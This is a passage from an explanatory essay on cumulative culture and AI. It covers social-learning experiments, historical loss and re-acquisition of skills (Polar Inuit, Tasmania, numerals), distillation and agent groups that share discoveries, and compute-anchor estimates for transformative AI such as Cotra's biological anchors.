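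In a second set of chains, students could also pass on a written theory, but the wheels improved no faster. Most theories covered only one of the two physical factors that matter, and students who inherited such a theory understood the factor it covered better and the other worse.

These results show that a chain can make progress without any member understanding the whole, but not that reasoning is unnecessary. The weights could take 20,736 arrangements, and a chain tried 25. The students tended to try sensible arrangements, such as putting more weight near the top of the wheel, rather than placing the weights at random. After comparing this experiment with later versions in Lyon and Gothenburg, *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* concludes that social learning is inseparable from causal reasoning. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*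 similarly attributes people's success at making baskets partly to their ability to predict the effect of a design change.

Copying may even discourage people from working out a rule. Derex and Boyd (2018), in *Social information can potentiate understanding despite inhibiting cognitive effort*, had people open a series of locked boxes by putting four keys into four slots. A hidden rule determined which of the 24 possible arrangements opened each box. Some people worked alone for 40 attempts. Others worked in groups of four, and for the first 30 attempts they saw the solution to any box another member had already opened.

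By the 30th attempt, group members opened their box 99% of the time, compared with 34% for people working alone. Ten attempts after the help stopped, the figures were 57% and 42%, a difference that could be due to chance. People working alone had a better than even chance of knowing the rule after three successes. Group members needed seven successes to reach that point, or 23 if someone else kept supplying the answers.

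When the rule was harder, the benefit of the help outweighed the lost effort. Only three of the 40 people working alone found that rule, compared with a third of the group members. Most of those working alone never opened enough boxes to have anything to reason about. Copied solutions therefore taught people less per example but gave them many more examples. The experiment also shows that measuring copying by performance alone can be misleading, since a success rate of 99% partly reflected answers that people could not yet produce themselves.

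A population can also pool weak evidence that would not be enough for any one member. In *Overcoming Individual Limitations Through Distributed Computation* (2022), Hardy, Krafft and colleagues asked people to classify imaginary gemstones using unreliable tests, which came out positive 60% of the time when a label was true and 30% when it was false. Each of ten generations got four new results per label. The best possible judge would be right about 74% of the time with four results and about 97% with all 40.

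In Hardy and colleagues' model, each person picks a random member of the previous generation, checks that person's belief against the new results, and either adopts it or tries somebody else. In a very large population, the share of people who hold a belief equals the probability that it is true given all the evidence so far, even if nobody has seen all of it. A substantial part of the participants' choices fitted this model.

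All of these mechanisms work only if learners can tell what works, whether from a score or from new evidence. When they can't, copying can preserve mistakes as well as it preserves discoveries. Saral, Singh and colleagues had successive generations of participants try to solve a problem, and found that costly solutions with no effect could develop and persist because they appealed to people. They compare these solutions to bloodletting and divination.

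### What the learners bring with them

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes objects that theories of social learning often treat the mind as a black box. *The form of uncertainty affects selection for social learning* explains that a common kind of model compares agents that only copy with agents that only learn alone, and leaves out the thinking behind their decisions. A rule such as "copy the most successful person" then appears to take no effort, but the learner has to judge who is successful, work out which of that person's actions mattered, and reconstruct the procedure from a few examples.

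Part of this objection doesn't apply to experiments with people, because their participants really do think. But their figures for the effort involved still leave out most of the thinking. In the sorting task, the software measured everybody's skill and displayed it next to their name, so learners didn't have to work out who was skilled, which might take months in ordinary life. They also arrived able to read, count and follow a demonstration. Similarly, the 35 minutes for a copied strategy in the network task covers only the new effort, not the very large inherited effort it built on.

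The size of the inherited part depends on what social learning requires. *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* argues that an ordinary ability to learn from rewards can account for several of the 26 or more copying rules that researchers have described. If so, evolution did not have to supply each rule separately. Heyes goes further and argues that people's distinctive ways of learning from others, which she calls "cognitive gadgets", are largely products of culture.

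### Generations of artificial learners

With artificial learners, researchers can remove most of this inheritance and start from random weights. Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, tested whether reinforcement learners learn more from the same amount of experience when it is divided among generations. The tasks were to guess a hidden sequence of digits, visit coloured goals in an unknown order on a small grid, and find a short route through a set of cities.

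In the main version, each generation starts with random weights and can watch agents from the previous generation act in the same environment. The chance of seeing them falls steadily from 100% at the start of training to zero at the end, by which point each new agent acts alone. Agents earn points only for their own performance, never for imitation, so they copy only if copying helps.

On Cook and colleagues' digit task, agents needed only one round of learning from their predecessors to beat an agent that had trained continuously for the length of five generations. On the route task they needed two rounds, though later generations improved little. On the grid task, the generations outperformed a single agent that had as much training as four generations combined.

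This advantage is smaller than it seems, partly because the comparison matches one line of descent with one long-lived agent. Each generation contained several agents, and in most of the experiments the next generation learned from the best of them. On the route task, two generations of eight agents had 4.8 million steps of experience between them, while one agent training for the length of five generations had 1.5 million. The group therefore found better routes in less time, but with more total experience.

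A fresh start also helps by itself. Agents that train for a long time tend to get stuck with whatever they learned first. Randomly resetting the last layers of a single agent's network improved its performance on the digit task, even with no predecessors to watch. Agents that combined resets with learning from earlier generations did best, so watching predecessors also helped.

In another version, the weights stay fixed and agents pass on only what they learn during an episode. They prepare by practising with an artificial expert that can see the whole environment. On the digit task, agents did worse later if the expert had been too accurate, because they relied on it and did not learn to explore. They also did worse if it had been too unreliable to be worth watching. The people with the locked boxes similarly thought less when others supplied the answers.

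### Training on a stronger model's solutions

Distillation passes strategies between language models more directly. In its 2025 report on R1, DeepSeek compared two ways of teaching a model with 32 billion weights to reason. It trained one copy with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science. It trained another to reproduce about 800,000 examples prepared with the much larger R1, most of which were worked solutions.

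| Test | Reinforcement learning (%) | Distillation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| MATH-500 (school mathematics) | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 |

The student did better on every test, and its training used less computation. But the comparison leaves out what it took to produce the teacher. DeepSeek later put the training of R1 at about 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000. The model R1 started from took another 2.8 million chip-hours, or about $5.6 million. Neither figure includes earlier research and failed experiments. The total is very large for one student, but DeepSeek trained six on R1's solutions, and each further student adds only the cost of its own training.

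The scores also depend on how well the reinforcement learning worked. In March 2025, Alibaba reported that its QwQ-32B, a model of the same size, scored 79.5% on AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning. Alibaba did not describe the data it used to prepare the model for that stage, so some of the ability may have come from another model's solutions. DeepSeek's result therefore shows that copying took less computation to reach a given level with the methods of early 2025, but not that a small model could never get there by trial and error.

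There is separate evidence that distillation gives a student strategies it lacked in practice. Yue and colleagues found that the usual reinforcement learning mostly made a model's existing solutions more likely. They also tested distilled models, which solved problems that the original model did not solve even after a great many attempts, as the theory of learning from worked steps would suggest.

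### Groups of agents that share their finds

Language-model agents can also exchange discoveries in writing, without changing any weights. In *AgentRxiv* (2025), Samuel Schmidgall and Michael Moor gave automated research teams a shared archive for the papers the teams wrote. The teams looked for better ways to prompt a small model to solve the problems in MATH-500. The model initially solved 70.2% of them. Teams that could read earlier papers raised this to 78.2%, while teams without access levelled off at about 74%. Three teams working in parallel with one archive reached 79.8%.

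The last improvement is too small to mean much. On a test of 500 questions, chance moves a score by about two percentage points, and these scores are the best of many tries. Three teams also spend roughly three times as much as one. The four-point gap between teams with and without the archive is better evidence that the papers helped, though the teams were improving their methods on the same questions used to score them.

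*Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) makes a fairer comparison because it holds the number of agents constant. Its agents rewrite their own code to program better. When they shared their experience across the whole group, the best agent solved 88.3% of the tasks in Polyglot, a test in several programming languages. The best agent from a method that keeps each line of descent separate solved 68.3%. When lines are separate, a useful change helps only the descendants of the agent that made it, much as good genes from different individuals can't be combined in one descendant without recombination.

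The underlying language model could already program in both cases. The agents discovered better ways of using that ability, such as tools and working routines, so the experiment measures how quickly a group accumulates improvements, not what it takes to learn to program.

### From minutes to centuries

Laboratory experiments can establish causes in a way that history can't, because nobody can rerun the Bronze Age to compare what happens when people can and can't see each other's success. Thompson and colleagues assigned people to populations at random, so there is little doubt that seeing the scores preserved gnome sort.

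Rates of discovery are much harder to carry over from experiments to real societies. The 600 people in the all-human network populations spent a total of about 140 hours on the problem. A village of 100 people has about 58 million waking hours in a century. If they spent just one in a thousand of those hours on a problem, they could find strategies hundreds of times rarer than those likely to turn up in such an experiment. For such strategies, copying would save far more than a factor of 240, provided that people could still learn them.

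But a rare find also has to survive for much longer. All 15 populations with machines had the strategy in the first generation after them, and nine still had it three generations later. On average, about 16% of the populations that still had it lost it each generation. At that rate, only one population in 900 would still have the strategy after 40 generations, or about 1,000 years.

Real skills have often lasted longer, so this extrapolation must leave something out. A population of eight can lose a strategy because two or three people performed badly, while a large one nearly always includes somebody who learned it well. Participants also had no chance to teach, correct a pupil's mistakes or come back the next day. And each experiment stopped at one good strategy, whereas much of human technology consists of inventions that depend on earlier ones. No laboratory chain has yet run long enough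 to measure what it takes to build such a sequence.

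## The historical record of accumulated culture

Researchers can judge what it took to develop skills over hundreds of generations only from indirect evidence, such as what happened to people who lacked or lost them.

### Starving where others lived well

In 1845, Sir John Franklin sailed from England with two ships to look for the Northwest Passage, the sea route along North America's northern coast. He had a carefully chosen crew, a large library and food for three years. Ice trapped both ships at King William Island. When the food ran short, the men set out on foot, and all of them died of starvation and scurvy. Lead from their tins may have made their condition worse. Yet the Netsilik, an Inuit people, had lived in the same place for almost a thousand years.

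Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) argue in *The cultural niche* that no individual is clever enough to work out how to live in most of the habitats people occupy. One of their examples is what a hunter on King William Island had to know to catch a seal in winter. Seals keep several breathing holes open in the ice, hidden under snow. The hunter opened a hole, smelled it to check that a seal still used it, felt out its shape with a curved piece of antler, covered most of it again and tethered a bit of down over the gap. Then he stood still in the dark, sometimes for hours, and struck when the down moved. Clothing, snow houses and lamps each required separate knowledge. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island from 1903, learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and then completed the first voyage through the Northwest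 Passage.

The comparison between Franklin and Amundsen is imperfect because Franklin had more than 120 men and Amundsen had six. Boyd and colleagues themselves call the region "harsh and unproductive, even by Arctic standards", so even expert hunters might have failed to feed a party of Franklin's size. Franklin's men also lived on the ships' stores at first, so they had little reason to learn how to survive there until it was too late.

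The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland provide better evidence. In the 1820s, an epidemic apparently killed many of their older and more knowledgeable members, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. This left the group without kayaks, bows or leisters (three-pronged fishing spears). It could no longer hunt caribou, and it caught few fish although the streams were full of them. People remembered that these tools had existed, but nobody managed to make them again in about 40 years. When Inuit from Baffin Island brought the tools back in about 1862, the Polar Inuit adopted them immediately and their numbers grew. The group had a few hundred members at most, so its failure suggests only that reinvention would have taken more than several thousand person-years, even for people who knew the tools had existed.

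### When copying helps a population

Copying usually takes less effort than finding something out, but Boyd and colleagues point out that this alone doesn't make a population better adapted. Suppose knowing which plants are safe to eat is worth 10 units of food, and working it out alone uses up 4. An independent learner gains 6. The first copiers gain 10, so they have more children and copying spreads. But as more people copy from other copiers, more of them end up with knowledge from before the environment last changed, and the average gain from copying falls. Copying stops spreading once that gain reaches 6, and everybody is then as well off as before anyone copied.

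Copying raises the average only if it also helps the population to produce better knowledge. It can help when people work things out for themselves if that is easy and copy if it is hard, or when they choose the most successful teachers, as in the sorting experiment by Thompson and colleagues. Copying also lets people start from what earlier generations improved. A small random change to a decent bow improves it about half the time, while a large change rarely does. If the best design is 40 small improvements away and each person can make two in a lifetime, nobody can reach it alone, but a line of people who each copy the previous generation's design can reach it in 20 generations.

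The psychologist Steven Pinker gives individual reasoning a much larger role in *The cognitive niche* (2010), which builds on a theory by John Tooby and Irven DeVore. Animals and plants defend themselves with speed, armour and poison, which take many generations to evolve, whereas a person who understands cause and effect can devise a trap in an afternoon. Pinker's example is a group of Yanomamö hunters in the Amazon who had smoked an armadillo's burrow and dug several holes without finding the animal. One of them tied a knot in a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it while the others listened at the ground for the knot. He broke the vine off at the entrance and laid it along the surface to mark the spot. They found the armadillo on their next attempt.

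Pinker accepts that the hunters inherited part of their skill, and Boyd and colleagues accept that people reason better than chimpanzees. They disagree about which contribution limits progress, and their examples often fit either answer. Boyd and colleagues describe how Greenlanders began putting keels on their kayaks. Early in the nineteenth century, hunters could not fire guns from a kayak because it veered off course before they could aim. In 1824, Jens Reimer tried trailing a line behind his, and then fixed a wooden plate to the stern, imitating a ship's rudder. Neither worked well. Younger hunters copied the plate badly, were embarrassed by the result and hid it below the waterline, where it turned out to keep the kayak straight. Small improvements followed over the next fifty years. The crucial step was an accident, but it happened only because Reimer had reasoned about the problem.

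Other researchers think the emphasis on copying has drawn attention away from invention. Singh, Acerbi and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond social learning*, cite an experiment in which bumblebees learned to pull a string for food. The behavior spread from one trained bee to most of the foragers in its colony, but almost no bee discovered it unaided. Perry, Carter and colleagues (2021), in *Not by transmission alone*, add that researchers have little data on how often animals invent behaviors, because most studies were not designed to record it.

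Derex (2022) explains in *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena* why small improvements eventually run out. Chimpanzees sharpen sticks with their teeth. They could probably learn to bite more skilfully, but biting crushes and dampens the fibres, which limits how sharp the point can get. Further improvement requires a different physical effect, such as the cutting power of a stone edge or, later, the hardening effect of fire. Each new effect raises the limit and allows another period of gradual improvement. Fitting a new effect into an existing tool often makes the tool worse before it makes it better, so somebody has to put up with a worse tool in the meantime. Adding up the effort behind many easy refinements therefore underestimates the effort it took to develop a technology.

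What people learn from others also affects how much they invent. *Socially guided individual learning mitigates the double-edged sword of pedagogy* (Perez and Derex, 2026) reports an experiment with 400 adults. Those who inherited a rule of thumb explored more widely than those who inherited a finished solution, and both groups did better than the people they had learned from.

### How many people it takes to keep a skill

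A society also has to keep relearning what it knows, because every expert dies. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, modelled how many learners this takes. In each generation, N people try to copy the most skilled person of the generation before. A typical copy falls short by an amount α, and the copies vary with a spread β. Most learners therefore end up worse than their teacher, but a few surpass the teacher through luck or experiment. Under Henrich's assumptions about the shape of this variation (a Gumbel distribution), the average skill changes in each generation by

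Δz = −α + β × (0.577 + ln N)

The first term is the loss from imperfect copying. The second is the gain from choosing the best of N copies as the next teacher. This gain grows slowly, since multiplying the number of learners by ten adds only 2.3β. Skill improves when N is larger than e^(α/β − 0.577) and declines when N is smaller. The threshold is about 620 learners if α is seven times β, and about 1,700 if α is eight times β, as it might be for a harder skill.

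Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. By the time Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal people on the mainland had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including nets, boomerangs and spear-throwers. One Tasmanian site had one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago, but only one for every 15 about 4,000 years ago, and bone tools then disappeared. Starting from an estimated population of 4,000, Henrich excluded children and the elderly and allowed for men and women learning different crafts, which left about 800 learners for any one skill. In a group of that size, the easier skill in the example above would improve and the harder one would decay. Similarly, the record shows that Tasmanian stone tools became somewhat finer while more complicated equipment vanished.

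Some archaeologists think the Tasmanians gave these things up because they no longer needed them. Henrich replies that the peoples of Tierra del Fuego lived in a similar but colder climate and used bows, barbed spears, fishing nets and sewn clothing. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and kept in contact with larger groups to the north. The evidence that the Tasmanians gave up fishing, the most famous of the supposed losses, is disputed. Fish bones disappear from Tasmanian sites about 3,800 years ago, but the earlier ones may have come from the stomachs of seals. Henrich says his argument doesn't depend on fishing, because it would be just as puzzling if the Tasmanians had never developed it.

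Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, object to the model itself. The model's main result depends on learners seeking out the best performer, whereas in many small societies children learn mostly from their parents. If everyone learns only from a parent, or copies whatever is most common, population size has no effect. Henrich had shown that the threshold stays the same when people mostly copy their parents, provided they sometimes copy the best performer. Vaesen and colleagues add that a shrinking population could keep a skill alive by practising more. That is a good objection to the claim that Tasmania had to lose its tools, but it still implies that skills need upkeep, because the society would have to make up for having fewer people with more hours of practice.

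Comparisons between islands provide a broader test. For *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd counted the fishing tools of ten Pacific island groups at the time of early European contact, and the working parts in each tool. In examples given by the science writer Matt Ridley, a stick for prying clams off a reef has one part and a baited bamboo crab trap has 16. Larger populations had more tools and more complicated ones. Hawaii, with 275,000 people, had 71 kinds of tool, while Malekula, with 1,100, had 13. Hawaii therefore had 250 times as many people but only about five and a half times as many kinds of tool, so if population size is the cause, its effect is weak, as expected from the logarithm in Henrich's formula.

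Ten islands are a small sample, and better fishing can also support more people, so the cause may run in the other direction. The anthropologist Dwight Read's *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* (2012) concludes that neither the Oceanic nor the Tasmanian data support the model. According to *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution* (2020), the data on hunter-gatherers fit a different explanation, that people make more elaborate tools where the risk of going hungry is greater. Kline and Boyd reply that earlier negative results came from continents, where nobody knows how much neighbouring groups learned from one another. This is a fair point, but it also makes the theory hard to refute on a continent. The theory isn't needed to explain the losses among the Polar Inuit, since the people who knew how to make kayaks had died.

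### Inherited ways of thinking

Societies that accumulate tools such as kayaks may also accumulate methods of thinking. Heyes calls these methods "cognitive gadgets", and her clearest example is literacy. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and most people's ancestors could not read until the last two centuries, so natural selection has not had time to produce genes for reading. Yet learning to read changes the brain so that, in most fluent readers, a patch of the visual system on the left side responds strongly to written words. This patch is in much the same place whatever the script. A specialized mental ability, with its own area of the brain, can therefore pass from one generation to the next entirely through teaching.

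Heyes suspects that imitation and mind-reading, the ability to work out what other people believe and want, have a similar origin. Birch and Heyes (2020), in *The Cultural Evolution of Cultural Evolution*, describe how this could have happened. Genetic evolution gave early humans longer childhoods, better memory and more self-control, all of which help with any kind of learning. Children who learned useful skills from their parents survived more often and passed the skills on. Later, families also passed on habits of attention, such as whom to watch, and then explicit rules, such as "learn to shape stone from whoever makes the most symmetrical tools". Once learners could choose among many teachers, good techniques spread much faster, because their spread no longer depended on the people who used them having more children.

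Birch and Heyes offer this as a hypothesis that deserves testing. Some of the best evidence comes from Nicaragua, where deaf children brought together in new schools from the late 1970s created a sign language. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas reported in 2009 that the first group of signers, by then adults, had few signs for thinking and knowing. They often failed a simple test of recognizing that a person in a story holds a false belief, which younger signers with a richer language passed. Over the next two years, the older signers' results improved as they learned more of these signs. This suggests that language helps people reason about beliefs, but not that the whole ability to understand other people is learned, because nobody doubted that the older signers had many other parts of that ability.

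If Heyes is right, each child has to learn mind-reading anew instead of inheriting it genetically. The few kilobytes to megabytes of selected genetic change since the split from chimpanzees would then account for less of human cognitive ability.

### Nearly four thousand years to reach zero

Number systems show the difference between first discovery and re-acquisition more clearly than tools do, because much of their history survives in writing. People do not invent exact counting automatically. In 2008, Michael Frank and colleagues reported that speakers of Pirahã, an Amazonian language without words for exact numbers, could lay out as many balloons as there were spools of thread when they could see both, but made mistakes when they had to remember the quantity.

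Scribes in Mesopotamia were pressing number signs into clay by about 3300 BCE, at first with different signs for different goods. By about 2000 BCE, their successors had a place-value system, in which a sign's value depends on its position, as the 3 in 35 means thirty. The system used base 60 and left a gap for an empty place, which was easy to misread. A symbol for the gap came into regular use only in the last few centuries BCE. In 628 CE, the Indian mathematician Brahmagupta wrote down rules for calculating with zero as a number. Europeans learned the Indian digits from Arabic books, and Fibonacci's textbook of 1202 promoted them to merchants, but Roman numerals and counting boards remained common for several centuries. The modern layout of long division dates from about 1600.

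Place value reduces any multiplication to a small table and a rule for carrying. In base ten, a pupil has to memorize 45 products of the digits from 1 to 9. With those, the pupil can multiply two n-digit numbers of any length using n × n small multiplications and some additions. A full table in base 60 has 1,770 products, and Babylonian scribes worked from written tables instead of memorizing them all. A learner who starts with the right notation therefore has much less to memorize and does not have to discover the method.

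Children today typically get from counting to long division in about five years of primary school, or 750 hours at 150 hours of mathematics a year. That is far less than the nearly four millennia between the first written numerals and Brahmagupta, but the millennia measure elapsed time rather than effort, and for most of them few people were trying to improve the notation. The Maya also arrived at place value and a zero, apparently without outside help, which suggests that the discovery was difficult but not extremely improbable. The figure of 750 hours leaves out the teacher's time, the pupil's ability to speak, and the pupils who never master long division.

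### What the totals count

No one can add up the effort behind all human knowledge, but several figures set rough bounds. The Population Reference Bureau estimated in 2022 that about 117 billion people had ever lived. At an average of 20 to 30 years each, that is between 2 and 4 trillion years of life. This far overstates the effort behind any particular strategy, since nearly all of those people never worked on it and a large share died in infancy. But it leaves out everyone who lived before about 190,000 BCE, when the Bureau's count begins, including the toolmakers from whom our species inherited its first techniques.

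Re-acquisition is easier to measure. In the early 2020s, the world's 4.7 billion adults over 25 had spent an average of just under nine years at school, or about 40 billion years in total. This total measures attendance rather than learning, and it leaves out what people learn elsewhere. Singh and colleagues report that an apprentice adze-maker in the New Guinean village of Langda starts at 12 or 13 and may need ten years to reach the highest level of skill. Hunters among the Ache of Paraguay don't reach their best marksmanship until they are about 40.

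The best figures for first discovery come from modern research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, measures how much research it takes to sustain a given rate of growth. It divides research spending by the wages of skilled workers to get an effective number of researchers. Doubling the number of transistors on a computer chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research effort has to double about every 13 years to keep growth constant.

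This finding depends on measuring progress in percentages. Doubling the transistor count of Intel's first processor, released in 1971, meant adding 2,300 transistors, while doubling a modern chip's count means adding tens of billions. Measured by transistors added, researchers have become vastly more productive. Percentages are a sensible measure for explaining economic growth, but they can't establish that a new idea of fixed difficulty now takes more work to find. The estimate also leaves out unpaid and informal research, and it can't account for discoveries that become useful decades later in another industry.

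### Text as stored effort

Much of what this effort produced survives in writing, and a language model trains on that writing. Someone typing 1,000 words an hour for 2,000 hours a year would need about 13 million years to produce as many words as Qwen3's training set contains. That figure covers only the typing. A page on long division takes an hour or two to write, but the method it describes took millennia to develop. Extracting the method from the page takes computation, but it doesn't require repeating the work that led to the method.

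Text stores some kinds of knowledge much better than others. The Polar Inuit could have described a kayak but couldn't build one, and a written description of an object often isn't enough to build it either. Authors leave out manual skills and most failed attempts, and they also record a great deal that is wrong.

Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans went further in *Science* in March 2025. They argued that large models are best understood as cultural and social technologies, like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, because they let people use what others have already learned. On this view, treating a model as an intelligent agent in its own right is a mistake. Gopnik had earlier argued with Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy that such models imitate well but innovate poorly. In one of their tests, people and models had to choose an object for drawing a circle without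 a compass. The models of 2023 were more likely than children to pick a ruler, which is associated with compasses, over a round-bottomed teapot, which could be used to trace a circle.

Since then, systems built on language models have produced results that were not in any training text. One is AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying 4 × 4 complex matrices, and OpenAI's claimed proof of the cycle double cover conjecture would be another if correct. These results show that a system trained on human culture can return more than people put into it. This holds even if the results are recombinations of existing ideas, since Perry and colleagues regard recombination as essential to human invention as well. Their example is the camera phone, which combined technologies that engineers already understood.

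Results such as AlphaEvolve's do not refute the claim about inheritance. Unlike a library, AlphaEvolve keeps the better of two programs, but its search produced only a small improvement on an existing method. The algebra, the programming language and the idea of a faster method all came from earlier human work.

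## Estimates that compare the routes on one scale

Researchers can compare a brain, a training run and the whole of evolution by converting each into FLOP. Cotra made the most thorough attempt in 2020, estimating how much computation it would take to train a *transformative model*, one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She started from a biological quantity, converted it into FLOP, and adjusted the result for how well human designs tend to compare with nature's.

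### One brain for thirty years

Cotra's simplest anchor is the computation that a human brain performs while a person grows up. Her figure for the brain draws on Carlsmith (2020), *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*. A brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and a typical neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses each second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for the effect of each signal gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. Carlsmith thinks 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software. He thinks there is less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10^21.

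Carlsmith also scaled up from the retina, the best understood part of the nervous system. An old estimate of the retina's computation implies 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second for the whole brain. Neural networks that predict the retina's signals use far more computation and imply 10^16 to 10^20. Carlsmith treats the higher range as only weak evidence that his main estimate is too low, because the networks may do more computation than the task requires.

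These figures estimate what would be enough, not the minimum. Carlsmith compares the exercise to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows that that many bricks are enough but not whether a better design could use fewer.

Thirty years last about 10^9 seconds, so a brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second performs about 10^24 FLOP by adulthood, according to *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*. This estimate, the *lifetime anchor*, leaves out the computation evolution needed to produce the brain. Carlsmith's main range for the brain's speed gives 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP. Cotra thought a machine would need more. According to CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, her reason was that human designs are generally less efficient than nature's. She raised the figure to about 10^27 FLOP, and after she gave less weight to very low amounts, her median was about 10^28.

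### Anchors from neural networks and the genome

Cotra gave 65% of the weight to estimates that assume engineers will train a very large neural network with the methods of 2020. She used the formula

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model performs per *subjective second*, the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in a second. P is the number of weights, and K × P^α is the number of samples training requires. H is the *effective horizon*, the length of each sample in subjective seconds. Epoch AI defines the effective horizon as the amount of data needed to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse.

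Cotra set F at about 10^16, ten times her estimate for the brain. She estimated P at about 3 × 10^14, based on the usual ratio of computation to weights in existing networks. That is more than 4,000 times the number of weights in Chinchilla.

The horizon was her largest source of uncertainty. If training takes 10^13 samples, a horizon of 100 seconds gives 10^31 FLOP and a horizon of 30 years gives 10^38, roughly the range of her medians. She thought short horizons would be enough for much paid work. A customer service call lasts several minutes, but the horizon may be much shorter because a model can learn most of what it needs from the next word or reply. Other abilities might require horizons of years, because natural selection may have shaped them through their effects over whole lifetimes.

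The scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues published two years later gives a figure similar to the low end of Cotra's range. At 20 tokens per weight, a model with 3 × 10^14 weights needs 6 × 10^15 tokens, and training it takes about 10^31 FLOP. That many tokens is about 170 times as much text as Qwen3's training set, so the supply of text would be an obstacle as well as computation.

The *genome anchor* keeps the same F but assumes that the model has roughly 750 million weights, about as many as the human genome has bytes. Fewer weights require fewer samples, but each sample is long, because training would have to evaluate a set of weights by how well the resulting mind performs over years. Cotra's median estimate was about 10^33 FLOP. If each sample lasts 30 years, that is enough compute for about 100 million lives, compared with about 2.6 billion lives in the human line since its split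 from chimpanzees. Nobody trains networks this way, and Cotra raised her estimate partly because existing designs look so unlike a genome.

| Anchor | Median in FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, with short, medium or long horizons | 10^31 to 10^38 | 15%, 30% and 20% |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any anchor suggests | No figure | 10% |

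Cotra's anchors are rival theories of what makes intelligence hard to produce, so the combined figure depends heavily on how plausible she found each theory. Averaging them doesn't reduce error the way averaging noisy measurements of the same quantity does.

### The anchors since 2020

xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, had one of the largest training runs with a published compute estimate. Epoch AI puts it at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 500 times the unadjusted lifetime anchor and a twentieth of Cotra's median for that anchor. The evolution anchor is 2 × 10^14 times larger than the Grok 4 estimate.

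Training GPT-4 used about 20 times as much computation as a brain does in 30 years, and GPT-4 still did not match an adult's general ability, so Cotra was right to raise the lifetime anchor. Her medians assume the methods of 2020. If better methods have made each FLOP three times as useful every year, Grok 4's training was equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods, ten times her median for the lifetime anchor. Grok 4 has not had an effect like that of the Industrial Revolution, so even the adjusted anchor looks too low, though models of this size may still have such an effect once people learn to use them.

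The evolution anchor is so far away that no training run has tested it.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander reviews how the report has held up. He credits Cotra with predicting that progress would come mainly from more computation, and with coming close on spending and the price of computing. But he thinks her median date for transformative AI, about 2050, is some twenty years too late. He mainly blames her estimate of *algorithmic progress*, the rate at which better methods reduce the computation needed for a given result. Cotra assumed about 30% a year, while later figures from Epoch AI suggest 200%, a threefold gain each year.

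Cotra based her estimate mostly on image recognition. Matching the performance of the 2012 network AlexNet took about 44 times less computation in 2019 than it had originally, so the requirement halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model, because researchers can't directly improve the training of something nobody has trained. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of her model.

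Suppose, for simplicity, that growth rates are constant and the target is 10^35 FLOP, twelve factors of ten above GPT-3. According to Alexander, Cotra expected effective computation to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it actually grew 10.7-fold. Reaching the target would take about 22 years at Cotra's rate and 12 at the actual rate. Correcting only her estimate of algorithmic progress reduces the 22 years to 13, while correcting only her estimate of growth in raw computation reduces them to 18. Alexander is therefore right that algorithmic progress was the larger source of error, provided that the factor of three is correct.

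Alexander's evidence that the corrected model works is much weaker. John Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, and the predicted date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030. Alexander notes that 2030 fits current expectations, but agreement with other forecasts does not show that a forecast is accurate.

He also argues that the shortest horizons can be ruled out, because models already do tasks that take people hours. This confuses the length of a task that a model can complete with the effective horizon, which concerns how soon training can detect an improvement. As in Cotra's customer service example, a model may learn to do long tasks mostly from short samples.

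### How fast a known ability gets cheaper

In 2019, OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2. By early 2026, Andrej Karpathy's small open project nanochat could train a model that matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes roughly breaks down the drop. Cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, software better fitted to the chips for 2.5, and better training data for 8. He did not check these factors in detail, but they show that a single price can reflect many kinds of improvement. Excluding hardware, the remaining factor of 100 means that efficiency slightly less than doubled each year.

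Published rates of algorithmic progress are mostly higher, and they vary widely.

- **About 3 times a year.** Epoch AI found that the training computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved roughly every eight months. This figure comes from pre-training and measures how well models predict text.
- **About 6 times a year.** Anson Ho and colleagues placed models on a common scale of benchmark scores in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Scores can improve through better data and later stages of training, even when the prediction of ordinary text does not.
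- **16 to 60 times a year.** Aaron Scher reached these figures in 2025 by looking at how little computation later models needed to catch up with a level that an earlier model had reached.

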